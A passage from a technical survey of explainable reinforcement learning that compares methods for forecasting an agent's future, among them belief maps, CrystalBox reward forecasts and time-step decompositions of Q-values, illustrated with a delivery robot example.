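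An explanation based on the earlier figures would match the robot's experience but misdescribe the building. Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorts objects. It gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, but they had no benchmark for this task. They tried the explanations on a physical robot with only one user.

Baier and Kaisers mentioned both the simulations and the 2019 success records in their snapshot objection. They said that such methods recover only small parts of the reasons for a decision. The explanations give summary probabilities or frequencies, and only for the events the designer chose to track.

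This is a fair description of a success rate. An explanation that cites a success rate has the same form as the rescue robot's explanation, which Baier and Kaisers found unsatisfying. If the delivery robot's designer tracked only deliveries, the table would not show how often the robot gets in other people's way. The reply is less fair to van der Waa and colleagues, whose simulation produces a particular sequence of events, although their sentence template then leaves out most of their order.

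### A map of every expected state

A program that tracks every state doesn't need a designer to choose events in advance. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield train a belief map alongside the Q-values. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) contains the expected number of times that the agent will later take each action in each state. Khan and colleagues calculate similar occupancy frequencies from a model of the world, but Yau, Russell and Hadfield's program learns them from experience.

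Whenever the agent corrects a Q-value, the program makes a matching correction to the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. After Recharge, the delivery robot's map would show one visit to the charged state, where the robot delivers, and one to "delivered". After Deliver, the map would show 0.8 visits to "delivered", 0.2 to "stranded" and one to "idle".

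Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this equality holds throughout training if both tables start at zero, since every correction affects both sides in the same way. The proof requires the state and action to determine the reward. They don't in blackjack, because the dealer's cards are random, so the team added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

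Because the equality holds even when the agent has learned badly, the map can show what a mistaken agent expects. If the delivery robot never got stranded in training, its map for Deliver would show one visit to "delivered" and none to "stranded".

Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games and compared its map with a simulation of what would actually happen. When the player held 7 and the dealer showed 5, the map overestimated the chance of eventually going bust after taking a card, which explained why this agent stopped taking cards too early. The simulation alone couldn't have shown this, because it used the correct probabilities.

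Yau and colleagues use a simple example to prove that a program can't in general compute such a map from finished Q-values. In it, an agent can go up or down at its first step, and either route can earn a total of 2. Both first actions have a Q-value of 2, so one can't tell from the value of the starting state which route the agent will take.

This proof covers only tasks with several equally good policies, but the problem also arises without ties, as in the delivery robot's world with uncertain rewards. The argument assumes that we have only the Q-values. If we also have a model of the world, we can simulate the trained agent, although this shows what would happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

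A map adds up visits without recording their order, so in the taxi problem the route to the passenger and the route to the destination overlap. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a simulation from the same start always gives the same result, but the map was much more spread out. The agent saw its situation only as one of 162 rough categories, so it couldn't tell similar starts apart.

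Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how the two differ. In one taxi state, this revealed two different routes that were equally good. In another, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

Full maps are practical only in small problems. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair needs a map with 3,000 entries, for a total of 9 million numbers. A neural network can approximate the maps, but the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues suggest using meaningful concepts instead of states, such as whether a chess piece is pinned. That would make the maps much smaller, but someone would again have to choose what to track.

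### Forecasts for a network controller already in use

Belief maps and learned success rates have to be set up before training starts. Network operators may already have a controller that works well and may not want to risk making it worse by retraining it. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) therefore trains a separate network to forecast the component Q-values of an already trained agent.

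One of their controllers chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video. Its reward rises with quality and falls when the quality changes or the video stalls. Simulating the future is difficult because nobody has a good model of how an internet connection will behave. The simulator used to train the controller replays recordings of real connections instead.

CrystalBox uses the same recordings. It lets the finished controller run on them and adds up the later rewards of each type c:

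G_c = r_c(now) + γ · r_c(one step later) + γ² · r_c(two steps later) + …

The new network learns to predict these totals from the state and the action by minimising its squared errors. Some replays begin with an action that the controller wouldn't have chosen, so that the network also learns about rejected actions. The network receives the state as the controller's internal representation, which makes learning easier.

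The user sees a bar for each type of reward, as in reward decomposition. Patel and colleagues give an example in which the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked very similar. LIME, which fits a simple model to the controller's outputs, highlighted the same inputs in both: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video and the amount of video already loaded. CrystalBox showed that high quality would probably cause stalling in the first state but not in the second.

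Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts on recordings kept out of training, both for this task and for a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. They compared CrystalBox with two methods that replay training recordings when a question is asked. One picks the recordings at random, and the other picks those similar to the current connection. CrystalBox had the lowest errors for every reward type in both tasks, for chosen and rejected actions. It answered in less than 10 milliseconds, while the replay methods took 50 to 250.

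This speed makes it possible to warn operators of trouble in advance. CrystalBox detected most long stalls with few false alarms, while the replay methods missed all of them. The replay methods detected more of the large drops in quality, but also raised more false alarms.

Training the controller and the forecasting network together didn't help. When Patel and colleagues gave more weight to the forecasts, the controller got worse and the forecasts didn't improve. When they gave more weight to the controller, it performed almost as well as one trained alone, but the forecasts got worse. Patel and colleagues suggest that the forecasts are hard to learn while the policy is still changing.

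The tests compare CrystalBox's forecasts with the rewards the controller then received. The controller may contain no forecast of stalling, so an accurate bar doesn't prove that it chose medium quality to avoid a stall. It might just have learned that medium quality works well with certain inputs. This matters a lot to an engineer who wants to know why the controller made a bad choice, though it may not matter to an operator who wants to know whether the choice was sensible.

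### Splitting a value by time step

Component Q-values don't show when rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for going down and 3.26 for going up. Splitting each Q-value by time step gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up. The drone prefers to go down because the coins come sooner.

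For the delivery robot with a low battery and a clear corridor, the split is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | 0 | +10 | 9 |
| Deliver | 0 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | −4 | +10 | 5 |

The robot's reward difference explanation (RDX) doesn't show that recharging delays the parcel by a step. If we also split its +2 for delivery by time step, we get −8 at the second step and +10 at the third. Someone who needs the parcel by the second step can then see that it will arrive too late if the robot recharges.

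But the +4 at the second step still averages the rewards for delivery and stranding, so the table, unlike the RDX, doesn't show the risk.

To learn the split, Towers and colleagues give the agent's network N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N are the expected rewards for the next N steps, and the last is the total of everything after that. If q₀, q₁, …, q_N are the forecasts for the best action in the next state, the targets for the current action are

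(r, γ · q₀, γ · q₁, …, γ · (q_{N−1} + q_N))

The program shifts the next state's forecast one step later and puts the reward the agent just received in front. For example, after recharging, the robot's forecast for Deliver is (0, +10, 0). Shifting it and putting the −1 reward for charging in front gives (−1, 0, +10). Each output needs its own target. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the total, it didn't learn the right split, since many splits have the same total.

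They tested the method on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They retrained finished DQN agents to make the new forecasts, which took about seven hours per agent. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN.

| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents play at least as well as the originals and have similar Q-values, but a retrained agent might not repeat a strange move that the original made, and its forecasts would then explain a different policy. The forecasts are closely tied to the retrained agent's own decisions, because it picks the action whose forecasts have the largest sum.

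In one Space Invaders frame, the reward forecast had peaks about every eight or nine steps, which is roughly how often the agent can hit an alien. The first two peaks were sharp, but the later ones were spread over several steps. Since the agents' rewards here were either 0 or 1, each expected reward was also the probability of scoring at that step. A forecast of 0.5 at each of two neighbouring steps could mean either that the agent is certain to score exactly once, at one step or the other, or that it has a separate 50% chance of scoring at each.

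Comparing two actions can be informative even to someone who knows little about the game. In one Seaquest frame, the forecasts showed a reward arriving slightly sooner if the agent fired than if it did nothing, and were the same after that. The choice therefore made almost no difference in the long run, probably because the agent would fire soon anyway.

Towers and colleagues also drew saliency maps for single forecasts. In Breakout, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. Mapping each forecast separates influences that a map of the whole Q-value mixes together. The 2024 paper contains no user study, and reward forecasts did little to help people in the later goal-identification test.

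### Adding probabilities of events

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, by Ruggeri and colleagues, also splits the future by time step, but the forecast can be about any outcome that the user defines. The expected outcome h steps ahead is

O_h(s, a) = E[ o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) ]

where the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. If o is the reward, this is the split used above. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at that step. For the robot's Deliver action, we could ask for the chance of being in "delivered" at the second step, 0.8, and the chance of being in "stranded", 0.2. That reveals what the average of +4 hides, but only if someone thinks of asking about stranding.

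The learning rule builds on values with a fixed horizon. Let Q_h be the expected total over the next h steps. After each step, the program moves Q_h(s, a) a little closer to

r + γ · Q_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in s′. For Recharge, the totals over one, two and three steps are −1, −1 and 9. Subtracting each total from the next gives the rewards at the separate steps: −1, 0 and +10. With discounting, we also have to divide the discount out.

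The agent's policy doesn't change, and the program can learn from actions the policy would not have taken. Like CrystalBox, it therefore works for an agent that has already been trained, although it needs more experience in the environment. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the rule converges when the values are stored in a table.

They also argue against simulating the future with a learned model, because the model's small errors add up over a long simulation, and a limited number of runs can cover only some of the possibilities. Forecasting each step directly avoids long simulations.

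The explanation leaves out rewards that come after the forecast ends. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the discounted total of the missing rewards is at most γ^H / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps covered. With γ = 0.99 and H = 40, this bound is about 67, while the largest possible total is 100. Even a detailed forecast could therefore leave out most of the action's value. The last output in Towers and colleagues' method at least shows how much value lies beyond the forecast.

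### Averages and particular courses of events

These methods all add information about the future that an ordinary snapshot lacks, but they differ in whose future they describe and how much of it they show the reader.

| Method | What the reader sees | What it requires | What the forecast describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | One likely course of events for each policy | A model of the world | The world, if the model is right |
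| Learned probability of success | An average for one event | A second table or network during training | The agent's experience in training |
| Belief map | Average visits to every state | A second table or network during training | What the agent learned to expect |
| CrystalBox | Average reward of each type | A finished agent, a simulator and recordings | The world, if the recordings are typical |
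| Value split by step (Towers) | Average reward at each step | Retraining the agent | What the retrained agent learned to expect |
| Outcomes split by step (Ruggeri) | Average rewards or chosen events at each step | A finished agent and more experience | The world under the agent's policy |

Baier and Kaisers' reply therefore still applies to most of the later methods, which forecast averages of chosen quantities. An average can also hide a later decision. Suppose there is an even chance that the corridor becomes blocked while the delivery robot recharges. At the charging point, the robot can also hand its parcel to a colleague for a reward of 8. It does this if the corridor is blocked, and otherwise delivers the parcel itself for a reward of 10. The average reward for this part of the plan is 9, which does not show the choice that the robot will have to make. Probabilities for the two outcomes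 would show that each happens half the time, but not that the outcome depends on whether the corridor is blocked.

A belief map comes closer to a search tree here, because its entries combine states with actions. It would show half a visit to "corridor clear, deliver" and half a visit to "corridor blocked, hand over". The user could then look up the maps for those two states to find out what follows each. In a problem with many states, though, a full set of maps would be too large to store and as hard to read as a search tree.
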